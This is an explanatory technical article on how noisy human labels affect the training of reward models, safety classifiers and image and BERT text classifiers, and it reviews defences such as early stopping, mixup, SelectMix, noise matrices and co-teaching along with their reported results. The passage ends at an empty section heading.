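# Robustness of reward models and safety classifiers to noisy human labels

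## Where wrong labels come from and what they do to training

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a prompt or a response and returns the probability that it is harmful, and the developer blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Both kinds of model learn from human labels, some of which differ from the labels a careful judge applying the intended standard would give. These errors are usually called label noise.

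Researchers have worked on label noise for decades, in recent years mostly with images. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reviews 62 training methods meant to withstand it and cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are corrupt. It also notes that most methods assume errors are unrelated to the content of the example. That assumption may be adequate when a worker clicks the wrong box under a photograph, but it is much riskier when someone has to read two long answers and pick one.

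### From choices to scores

To collect training data for a reward model, a developer samples two responses to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this scheme on short clips of Atari games and simulated robots, partly because people in some domains found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. For language models, the reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes.

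A choice is not a score, so training needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players: the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one side beats the other. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response labelled as preferred, y⁻ for the other one and r for the score. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

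The difference in the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance and a margin of 2.20 means 90%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Its loss has the same shape:

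loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β is a constant. The log ratios replace the scores, so a wrong label in DPO pushes the two responses apart in the wrong direction, as it does in a reward model. A safety classifier typically needs only one score per text, which σ turns into a probability of harm.

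### Slips, close calls, shared bias and different standards

Papers on noisy preferences use the word "noise" for at least four different things.

Slips are mistakes that the annotator would correct on a second look. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences with simulated teachers, imitates slips by flipping the teacher's answer with a fixed probability ε. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes noise in general to distractions or malicious edits that reverse the record of an annotator's sound preference.

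Close calls are pairs in which neither response is clearly better. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, acknowledged that such queries have no unambiguous ground truth, and similar outputs played a large role in its training data.

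Shared bias is a tendency that most annotators have and the developer did not intend, such as preferring long answers or judging a clip by its last few moments, as one of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* does. Hiring more annotators does not remove it, and agreement rates do not reveal it, because people with the same bias agree with each other. For that reason, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who labelled its training data.

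Labels can also differ because annotators apply different standards. Two careful, consistent annotators can disagree because one is less tolerant of refusals and the other is less tolerant of risk. A company and its contractors can differ in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts that early projects found a mismatch between the researchers' goals and the labels they had paid for, and that one team responded with detailed instructions, an open channel to the labelers and regular feedback. Whether such a label is wrong depends on whose standard the developer means to apply.

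Voting among labelers corrects some wrong labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, a modest gain for three times the labour. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias that all three labelers share. Part of the remaining 23% may also be close calls on which the researchers could have chosen either answer.

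### Why close calls fit the model and flipped clear cases do not

The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement between annotators on close pairs. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer response A, the best-fitting margin is 0.20, at which the model predicts 45 votes for B. Those 45 labels show how close the pair is, and discarding them would make the reward model overconfident. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* offers some support for this, reporting that labels annotators marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit.

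Under Bradley–Terry, flipped labels on clear cases should be very rare, because the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 it is 0.7%. Christiano and colleagues argued that raters instead have a constant probability of making a mistake, however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Without such a floor, a few flipped labels on clear cases do a lot of damage. Xu and colleagues give each pair's weight in a DPO update as one minus the predicted probability of the recorded label. At a margin of 5, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.007 and a flipped one a weight of 0.993, so it takes about 148 correct labels to balance one flip.

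More data does not fix this, because random flips produce preference shares that no set of scores can reproduce. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the two score margins of 2.20 add up and predict that A beats C in 98.8% of comparisons. If one label in five is then flipped at random, the recorded shares become 74%, 74% and 79%. The first two shares now give margins of about 1.05 each, which together predict that A beats C in 89% of comparisons rather than the recorded 79%.

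### Random and structured noise

Label noise is random when the probability of an error does not depend on the example's content, and structured when it depends on the content or the annotator. The literature on images describes noise with a transition matrix T, in which the entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i gets label j. Song and colleagues call the noise symmetric if every wrong class is equally likely, and asymmetric if some are more likely than others, as when a dog is mislabelled as a cat more often than as a fish. For a safety classifier, the matrix has two rows, one for harmful texts and one for harmless texts, and their error rates can easily differ. For example, annotators may miss 5% of harmful texts and flag 20% of harmless ones. Using a single matrix for the whole dataset assumes that all texts within a class are equally likely to be mislabelled. With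 instance-dependent noise, the probabilities vary with the text.

Preference pairs don't fit this scheme well. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, as Xu and colleagues point out, so "the first one is better" is not a class in the way that "dog" is. With random noise, the matrix reduces to one number, the flip rate ε. The two rows can differ only if someone orders the responses by a feature, such as putting the shorter one first.

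How much that matters is easy to calculate. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the probability that appears in the data when errors depend on both the content and the true label. If p is the true probability that people prefer a given response, a the share of judgements for it that get flipped, and b the share of judgements against it that get flipped, then

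observed probability = (1 − a) p + b (1 − p).

The first case is random flips, with p = 0.9 and a = b = 0.2. The observed probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model becomes underconfident, but it still ranks the better response first.

If people prefer the shorter of two responses with probability 0.6, and 40% of the judgements in its favour are flipped while those in favour of the longer one are unchanged, the observed probability falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A reward model that fits these data perfectly will prefer the longer response, even though only 24% of the labels are wrong. Flipping 24% of all labels at random would have left the observed probability at 0.55, with the shorter response still preferred.

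The reversal happens because the errors are one-sided. Menon and colleagues proved that if the flip rate depends on the content alone, so that a = b for each example, and stays below one half, the best yes-or-no decision is the same on noisy data as on clean data, even when the rate varies widely between examples. The flip model of Xu and colleagues meets these conditions if its rate stays below one half. It estimates ε from features such as the average length of the two responses and the size of the gap between them, but not from which is longer, so it can represent pairs that are hard to judge but not annotators who favour long answers.

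The theorem assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit them, and its guarantee covers only decisions made at a probability threshold of one half. Safety classifiers often use other thresholds. If 10% of labels were flipped at random, a developer who wanted to block everything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful would have to set the threshold at 18% for a classifier trained on those noisy labels. If the flip rate varies between texts, the correct threshold varies with it.

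### Memorisation and early stopping

The points above concern a model that fits the recorded proportions, but real networks can fit the individual labels. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training set no matter what share of its labels was corrupt. They report that the common remedies (data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation) did not close the gap in accuracy on new data. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) defines a network as having memorised an example's labels when its output matches their empirical distribution. For instance, if two of an example's three labels are "1", a network that has memorised them gives "1" a probability of two thirds.

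When a pair has a single label, the label distribution is 100% to 0, and only an infinite margin matches it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that single comparison favours the third option with probability 0.27. When it does, the loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises without limit, and a policy trained on the scores ends up choosing that option, despite its true reward of 0. The label is an ordinary minority vote rather than an annotator's mistake, and it would be harmless among a hundred votes on the same pair.

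Early stopping is the oldest defence. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorised noise. If training stops in time, the model has learned most of the pattern and little of the noise. Developers of reward models arrived at a similar practice. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reward model's test loss got worse after one pass through the data. The report on Cohere's language model, *Command A* (2025), describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass. Cohere's team trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, and then moved on to about 350,000 better ones. They also used soft labels,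 with a target of 0.999 for the most trusted pairs, which corresponds to a large but finite margin of 6.9, and a target of 0.5 for trusted ties.

There is some evidence that brief training leaves errors unmemorised. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of rated dialogues, and the margin, averaged across the models, was negative for about a quarter of the pairs they had trained on. But the argument for stopping early assumes that the noise has no pattern. "Longer is better" is a very simple pattern, and nothing in the results of Arpit and colleagues suggests that a network would learn it late.

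### How much disagreement there is, and what it costs

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates for preference labels from people, language model judges and reward models.

| Dataset | People | Language models | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot questions) | 19–37 | 15–34 | – |
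| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | – | 22 | 21.3–27 |
| Chatbot Arena | – | 22–36 | – |
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | – | from 27.9 | – |
| Meta Helpful–Safety | – | from 41.4 | 35.5–36.8 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | – | – | 26.3 |
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | – | – | 34.8 |

The 20–40% range that Gao and colleagues call noise is better described as disagreement, because two annotators who make no mistakes will still differ on close calls. If every pair in a dataset had a true preference probability of 0.83, two such annotators would agree 72% of the time, which is the rate in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, which Wang and colleagues cite, could likewise reflect any mixture of mistakes, close calls and different standards.

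Gao and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how much noisy labels harm training. For summarisation and for helpful dialogue, they trained a separate gold reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model ranked them. The researchers then corrupted the rankings by flipping labels at random, drawing each label from a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature, or adding Gaussian noise to the scores before comparing them. Finally, they trained the language model on these rankings with DPO and counted how often the gold model scored its new outputs above its old ones.

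Adding ten points of label noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. (Xu and colleagues repeat the figure of 30 without its range.) The trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where the labels are random. Stronger regularisation did not help, and more dropout did significant harm.

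The experiment's settings also show that "noise" is an ambiguous term. At a temperature of 1, the second method draws labels exactly from the Bradley–Terry model, as the loss assumes, yet the researchers' calibration puts the noise rate of these labels at 20–25% for the summaries and 25–30% for the dialogues.

At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate matters but the type does not. However, the types responded differently to filtering. Keeping only pairs on which the gold model was at least 80% confident improved results for temperature and Gaussian noise, though it discarded over half the pairs, and it did not help with random flips. A developer with real data has no gold model to filter with, so the gain is more an upper bound than an estimate of what filtering would achieve in practice. The conclusion about types is also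 limited to noise that does not favour one side, as a preference for long answers does. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of error that reverses a ranking with 24% of the labels wrong.

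## Mixup on images with randomly corrupted labels

Early stopping works only if the developer knows when to stop. Mixup also makes memorisation harder, but by changing the training data so that a mislabelled example almost never appears twice in the same form. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *mixup* as a general method for improving classifiers and tested it on corrupted labels.

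### The algorithm

An image is a grid of numbers, and its label can be written as a list with a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for every other class.

1. Take a batch of images and pair each with a random partner, for instance by shuffling a copy of the batch.
2. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α).
3. Average the two images pixel by pixel: x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂.
4. Average the two labels with the same weight: ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.
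5. Update the network on the mixed images and mixed labels only.

Suppose the first image is a cat, the second is a truck, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the truck picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. The loss is −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(truck), where p is the network's output. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives cat 70% and truck 30%. An output of 99% cat and 1% truck has a loss of 1.39, so mixup penalises overconfidence.

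The constant α controls how evenly the two images mix. As α approaches 0, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. At α = 32, about 95% of draws fall between 0.38 and 0.62, so nearly every training image is a roughly even blend of two images. Milder mixing can work better when the labels are clean. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got improvements with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit.

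### CIFAR-10 with up to 80% of labels replaced

Zhang and colleagues made three copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images in ten classes, and randomly replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels. They left the test labels intact. On each copy they trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They compared ordinary training, mixup with α of 1, 2, 8 or 32, dropout, and mixup combined with dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and they regarded it as the best existing defence against noisy labels.

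The table gives their error rates, in per cent, for the best setting of each method. "Best" is the lowest test error at any point in training, and "last" is the test error after epoch 200. The two columns on the right show how often the final network's predictions differed from the labels it was trained on.

| Labels replaced | Method | Best test error | Last test error | Training error, intact labels | Training error, replaced labels |
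|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ordinary training | 12.7 | 16.6 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 20% | Dropout | 8.8 | 10.4 | 5.26 | 83.55 |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.27 | 86.32 |
| 20% | Mixup, α = 4, and dropout | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.92 | 85.02 |
| 50% | Ordinary training | 18.8 | 44.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 50% | Dropout | 14.1 | 15.5 | 12.71 | 86.98 |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 5.84 | 85.71 |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 8, and dropout | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.56 | 87.90 |
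| 80% | Ordinary training | 36.5 | 73.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 80% | Dropout | 30.9 | 35.1 | 29.84 | 86.37 |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 25.3 | 30.9 | 18.92 | 85.44 |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 8, and dropout | 24.0 | 24.8 | 19.70 | 87.67 |

Ordinary training memorised more than 99% of the replaced labels. With mixup, the network disagreed with about 86% of them. If the replacements were uniform over the ten classes, a network that had learned nothing from them would disagree with 90% and match the rest by chance, so mixup prevented most of the memorisation. Dropout prevented about as much but fitted the intact labels much less closely. With 20% of the labels replaced, mixup's best error was 5.9%, close to the 5.6% that the same network reached by ordinary training on clean labels.

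Early stopping alone could have achieved much of mixup's improvement over ordinary training's final error. At 50% corruption, stopping ordinary training at its best epoch would have cut the error from 44.6% to 18.8%, and mixup's best result was 7.5 points lower than that. But mixup also made the timing of stopping much less important, because its error rose by only 1.4 points between the best epoch and the last.

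All of these figures are somewhat optimistic. Zhang and colleagues mention no separate validation set with clean labels, so they appear to have chosen both the best epoch and the best α using the test set. Mixup with dropout also had more settings to choose from than mixup alone, so its lead of 0.4 points at 50% corruption means little. Its advantage in the last epoch at 80% corruption is harder to explain by selection, with an error of 24.8% against 30.9%.

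### Why stronger mixing makes memorisation harder

Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that a larger α produces training images further from the originals, and that a network can learn blends of real examples more easily than it can memorise blends that involve random labels. In ordinary training, the network sees a truck mislabelled "cat" 200 times, so it can learn to recognise that one picture. With α = 32, the truck is almost always blended about equally with another photograph, and the target changes depending on that photograph. To memorise the error, the network would have to detect this particular truck in any blend, and the training set contains 2.5 billion ordered pairs of images. Learning the features that trucks share, however, helps with thousands of other images.

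The best α rose from 8 at 20% corruption to 32 at the higher rates, which fits this account but doesn't establish it. *mixup* also reports an experiment on clean labels that shows which parts of the method matter. Ordinary training had a test error of 5.5% and mixup 4.2%. Mixing each image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave 5.0%, and mixing the images without mixing the labels gave 5.2%. *Model-agnostic Approaches to Handling Noisy Labels When Training Sound Event Classifiers* (2019) tested mixup on sound recordings with real-world label errors. It likewise suggests that a constant supply of new blends hinders memorisation, and says the question needs deeper analysis.

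### Label noise that mixup creates

Averaged labels can be wrong even when both original labels are right. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the mixed label with the correct label for the mixed image x̃. If fⱼ(x) is the true probability that image x belongs to class j, mixup assigns class j the probability λfⱼ(x₁) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x₂), while the correct value is fⱼ(x̃). They count the label as noisy if these two sets of probabilities have different top classes, and show that the probability of this is at least half the largest gap between the two values for any class. The gap is zero for all pairs only if the true probabilities change linearly as one image fades into the other. In the worst case, the blend looks like a third class and the mixed label is certain to be wrong. This noise is structured because it depends on what the two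 images show.

To see whether it does harm, they trained a ResNet-18 with and without mixup on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, for up to 1,600 epochs and without cropping or flipping the images. From about epoch 200, test accuracy fell steadily with mixup but not with ordinary training. The mixup network's test error therefore followed a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising. The turning point came sooner with smaller training sets and considerably later with cropping and flipping. Switching from mixup to ordinary training partway through avoided the decline, but switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late did not recover the lost accuracy.

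Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the curve with a simplified regression model. The distance between the learned and correct parameters has two parts: the initial error, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt) over training time t, and the effect of the noisy labels, which grows in proportion to 1 − e^(−kt). The initial error dominates early in training, and the effect of the noisy labels dominates later. Arpit and colleagues similarly found that networks learned shared patterns before they memorised noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a regression model may not fully explain classification.

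Their analysis suggests a possible drawback of large α. In a small regression experiment, the error began to rise sooner with λ fixed at 0.5 than with λ drawn uniformly, because mixing two examples equally creates the most noise. Yet α = 32, the best setting for mixup alone at 50% and 80% corruption, keeps λ close to 0.5. Strong mixing may therefore protect the network from the annotators' errors while adding more errors of its own. Neither paper measured this trade-off on corrupted images.

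### How people judge mixed images

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, compared the averaged labels with human judgments. They showed 81 participants a total of 2,070 mixed CIFAR-10 images, told them which two classes each one contained, and asked for the proportions and a confidence rating. The median answer was close to 50% for even blends, but it followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as the mixing weight changed. For some images, the answers were far from the averaged label. Participants judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Average confidence fell from 0.79 for blends with a weight of 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.63 for even blends, which a large α produces most often. In a follow-up where eight people could name any class, some put probability on classes that neither picture belonged to.

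In training, human labels worked better than standard mixup labels only when they were softened using participants' confidence ratings. Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images plus the 2,070 mixed ones and measured how well the outputs matched the spread of human answers on new images. The loss, for which lower is better, was 2.02 without the mixed images, 1.65 with standard mixup labels, 1.78 with the participants' average proportions, and 1.48 with those proportions softened. A mixed label can evidently be useful in training without matching what people see. CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are ambiguous before any mixing, so the mismatch could be larger or smaller on sharper photographs.

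### SelectMix and human errors

Plain mixup treats all labels alike, so it blends wrong labels into correctly labelled images. In *SelectMix*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) mix an image only if its label looks suspicious. They split the noisy training set into K parts and predict the class of each image with a network trained on the other parts. If the prediction matches the recorded label, they train on the image unmixed. Otherwise, they mix it with a partner image and set the target to λ times the recorded label plus (1 − λ) times the predicted one.

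*SelectMix* gives two different rules for choosing the partner image. Its overview takes the partner from the predicted class, but its detailed algorithm takes it from images that the network assigns to the recorded class. For example, if a truck has the label "cat" and the prediction "truck", the first rule blends two trucks, but the target still gives "cat" a weight of λ. The second rule blends λ truck with (1 − λ) cat, but the target is λ cat and (1 − λ) truck, so the weights are reversed unless λ is 0.5. The method's stated purpose is to make the label match the content of the mixed image, and neither rule does this.

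Liu, Li and colleagues tested it on random noise and on labels from real annotators. The human labels come from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), for which three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labeled each CIFAR-10 training image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. A harder version, called "Worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which raises the error rate to 40%. The mistakes were structured, since workers confused trucks with cars far more often than with anything else, and confused animals mostly with other animals.

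The next table converts the accuracies in *SelectMix* to test errors in per cent. Each cell gives the error at the best epoch, followed by the average over the last ten epochs. "Mixup on predictions" is a control that replaces every recorded label with the cross-validated prediction and then applies plain mixup.

| Noise in CIFAR-10 labels | Ordinary training | Mixup | Mixup on predictions | SelectMix |
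|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 13.9 / 17.7 | 8.4 / 13.0 | 7.8 / 8.1 | 7.4 / 7.5 |
| Random, 40% | 17.0 / 35.1 | 15.6 / 30.5 | 10.0 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 9.0 |
| Random, 80% | 68.2 / 82.5 | 43.1 / 78.5 | 59.2 / 61.6 | 55.6 / 57.9 |
| Human, one worker, 17% | 13.9 / 17.6 | 8.9 / 12.6 | 8.0 / 8.3 | 6.7 / 6.9 |
| Human, "Worst", 40% | 22.8 / 37.6 | 17.6 / 31.8 | 11.7 / 12.0 | 9.5 / 9.8 |

SelectMix did well at moderate noise rates, including on human errors, but the control shows that most of the gain came from replacing labels. On the "Worst" labels, replacing labels with the network's predictions cut the final error from plain mixup's 31.8% to 12.0%, and adding selective mixing lowered it to 9.8%. At 80% random noise, plain mixup's best epoch was better than SelectMix's, probably because a network trained on such data can't predict the classes well enough to correct the labels.

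The plain mixup baseline also looks weak. Its final error was 30.5% at 40% noise, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 12.7% with half of the labels replaced and α = 32. A smaller α could explain much of the difference. Liu, Li and colleagues also cite the over-training paper for the claim that mixup lowers accuracy by 12 points at 40% noise. That paper does not contain that result, and in Liu, Li and colleagues' own experiment mixup beat ordinary training at 40% noise.

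The human errors in this test were also easier to correct than a shared bias would be. In Wei and colleagues' data, a majority vote of the three workers lowers the error rate to 9%, so the vote was right for roughly three-quarters of the images mislabeled in the "Worst" set. If most workers had made the same mistake on the same kind of image, the cross-validated network would probably have learned it too, and its predictions would have matched the wrong labels.

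Newer methods do more to correct labels before mixing images. In *XMix*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) select images that probably have correct labels, relabel the rest based on similar-looking images, and then apply mixup. They report an error of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 at 80% random noise, against 24.0% for the best result in *mixup*. Part of that improvement comes from DINOv2, a large image network pretrained on other data without labels, which XMix uses to find similar images.

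### Conditions of the original experiment

In the 2017 experiment, every input was a grid of numbers of the same size, so averaging two inputs gave another valid input. Sentences can't be averaged this way, so mixing texts means mixing their embeddings inside the network. Zhang and colleagues tried the equivalent on images with clean labels. Mixing after the early layers worked nearly as well as mixing pixels, with an error of 4.4% at the first position they tested. At the fourth position, the error was 6.0%, higher than without mixing.

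The label errors were also random, which matters because mixup leaves the average label of each kind of image unchanged. If 80% of labels are replaced uniformly across ten classes, an image of a truck still has a 28% chance of the label "truck" and only an 8% chance of each other label. One-sided errors can make a wrong label the most likely one, as with preference pairs. If annotators label 60% of trucks seen from the front as cars, "car" is the most likely label for those images at any value of α.

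Finally, averaging the labels has some meaning for these image classes. A target of 70% cat and 30% truck roughly describes a blend of the two pictures, though people would often choose other proportions. It is less clear what the average of two preference pairs would describe, since their labels refer to different prompts and responses. Zhang and colleagues expected mixup to extend easily to predicting numbers, but found it less obvious how to apply it to structured outputs, such as the outlines of objects in an image.

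## Image-classification defences tested on a BERT text classifier

Mixup needs inputs that can be averaged. Several other defences from image classification change only the output, the labels or the choice of training examples, so they work on texts without modification. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tried four of them on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that turns a text into an embedding of 768 numbers. To classify texts, a developer adds an output layer that converts the embedding into a probability for each class, then trains the network on labelled examples. A safety classifier can work the same way with two classes, harmful and safe.

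Earlier work gave some reason to expect the defences to help. One study had reported a 30% improvement from noise handling on an older kind of text classifier. Another had found that BERT withstood label errors well without a defence, but it covered only one type of error, used clean labels to decide when to stop training, and compared no defences.

### Four defences

The first defence places the transition matrix T after the network's output. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i, the matrix converts it into a prediction of the recorded label:

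qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ.

Training compares q with the recorded labels. After training, the developer removes the matrix and uses p. Suppose annotators label 45% of sports articles as business. A network that is certain an article is about sport outputs p = 1 for sport, and the matrix turns this into 55% sport and 45% business, matching the labels. Without the matrix, the network itself would have to output 55% for sport to fit the same labels.

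The second defence learns the matrix along with the network. The matrix starts with values that represent no errors, and a penalty on the squares of its entries (regularisation) keeps them small during training. Its rows need not add up to one, so it may not be a valid table of probabilities.

Co-teaching, the third, drops suspicious examples. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and repeat three steps for each batch:

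1. Compute the loss of every example under both networks.
2. Let each network select the examples with the smallest losses.
3. Update each network on the examples that the other one selected.

The share of each batch that a network selects starts at 100% and falls over the first ten epochs to one minus the label error rate. With half the labels wrong and a batch size of 128, each network then passes 64 examples to the other.

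Co-teaching depends on small-loss selection, which assumes that the examples a network fits easily early in training are correctly labelled. Networks memorise wrong labels late in training, so until then a large loss suggests that a label is wrong. A network that chose its own examples would reinforce its own mistakes, so co-teaching uses two networks, whose mistakes partly differ. On handwritten digits with 45% of each digit's labels changed to one particular wrong digit, Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.5% for ordinary training, 80.9% for small-loss selection with one network and 87.6% for co-teaching. They assumed that the developer knows the error rate or can estimate it from validation data.

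Label smoothing, the fourth, mixes each recorded label with equal probabilities for all classes, which discourages overconfidence.

To rule out estimation mistakes, Zhu and colleagues gave the first defence the true matrix and gave co-teaching the true error rate. A developer with real data has neither, so these two results are closer to a best case.

### Random errors in English, rule-made errors in Hausa and Yorùbá

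The experiments added label errors to two English datasets: AG-News, with 108,000 training articles in four classes, and IMDB, with about 21,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. "Uniform" errors are spread equally across all wrong classes, while "single-flip" errors change each class to one particular wrong class. The two types are the same for IMDB because it has only two classes. Neither type depends on the content of the individual text.

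The other two datasets are small collections of news headlines in Hausa (2,045 for training) and Yorùbá (1,340). Automatic rules assigned their labels, for instance by matching names against a list of African countries and capitals to identify the class "Africa". Judged against human labels, 50% of the rule-made labels in Hausa and 33% in Yorùbá were wrong.

Every method except one control, which trained until the loss stopped falling, used early stopping on a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training set. Clean validation labels would have helped only a little on AG-News, adding about 0.6 points at 60% uniform errors and 2 points at 70%. The difference was between 1 and 2 points on the African headlines.

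The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test labels, averaged over five runs for the English datasets and ten for the others.

| Errors in training labels | Clean labels | No early stopping | Early stopping only | True matrix | Learned matrix | Co-teaching | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 70% uniform | 94.4 | 43.8 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| AG-News, 45% single-flip | 94.4 | 64.7 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
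| IMDB, 40% | 94.0 | 65.1 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| IMDB, 45% | 94.0 | 59.0 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 80.6 |
| Yorùbá, 33% rule-made | 74.5 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| Hausa, 50% rule-made | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 31.7 | 46.4 |

With 70% of the AG-News labels wrong, BERT with early stopping lost only about 9 points of accuracy. On Hausa, where fewer labels were wrong, it lost more than 35. The defences improved little on early stopping, by just under 4 points at most with injected errors and 1.2 points at most with errors from labelling rules. No method was best in every test, and the biggest gains came from the two that were given the true noise matrix or the true error rate.

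Early stopping also barely helped on the rule-made labels, raising accuracy by less than one point on Yorùbá and not at all on Hausa. On AG-News with 70% of the labels wrong, it raised accuracy by 42 points.

### Why random errors stand out and rule-made errors do not

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues recorded the loss of every training example at early stopping. On AG-News with 70% uniform errors, the losses of correct and incorrect labels formed two groups that barely overlapped.

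A small calculation shows how this can happen even with so many wrong labels. A wrong label is equally likely to be any of the three wrong classes, so each accounts for 23% of the labels and the correct class for 30%. If the network recognises the topic of every article and fits these proportions, a correct label has a loss of 1.20 and a wrong one 1.46. The gap is narrow, but both losses are the same for every article, so a threshold between them would find all the wrong labels.

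They then measured how well such a threshold works, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. With injected errors, BERT easily exceeded 90% without any defence. With rule-made errors the area was much lower, which means BERT was fitting wrong and correct labels at similar rates. The defences did not increase the area in either case.

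This is probably because the rules make errors that follow patterns in the text. The rule for "Africa" would give that label to a headline about a football match in Ghana, even if the correct topic were sport. A network that learns the rule's list of countries will confidently predict "Africa" for this headline, and its loss will be as small as for a correct label. Small-loss selection would then keep the wrong label, and it could also discard a correct label that contradicts the rule.

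The rules that produced the Hausa labels also chose one of the wrong classes for "Nigeria" headlines at least as often as the right one, which most methods assume never happens. The true matrix should be able to correct for this if all headlines of a class are equally likely to be mislabelled, but it did no better than early stopping. That condition almost certainly fails, because the rules depend on particular words.

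### The same texts with different kinds of error

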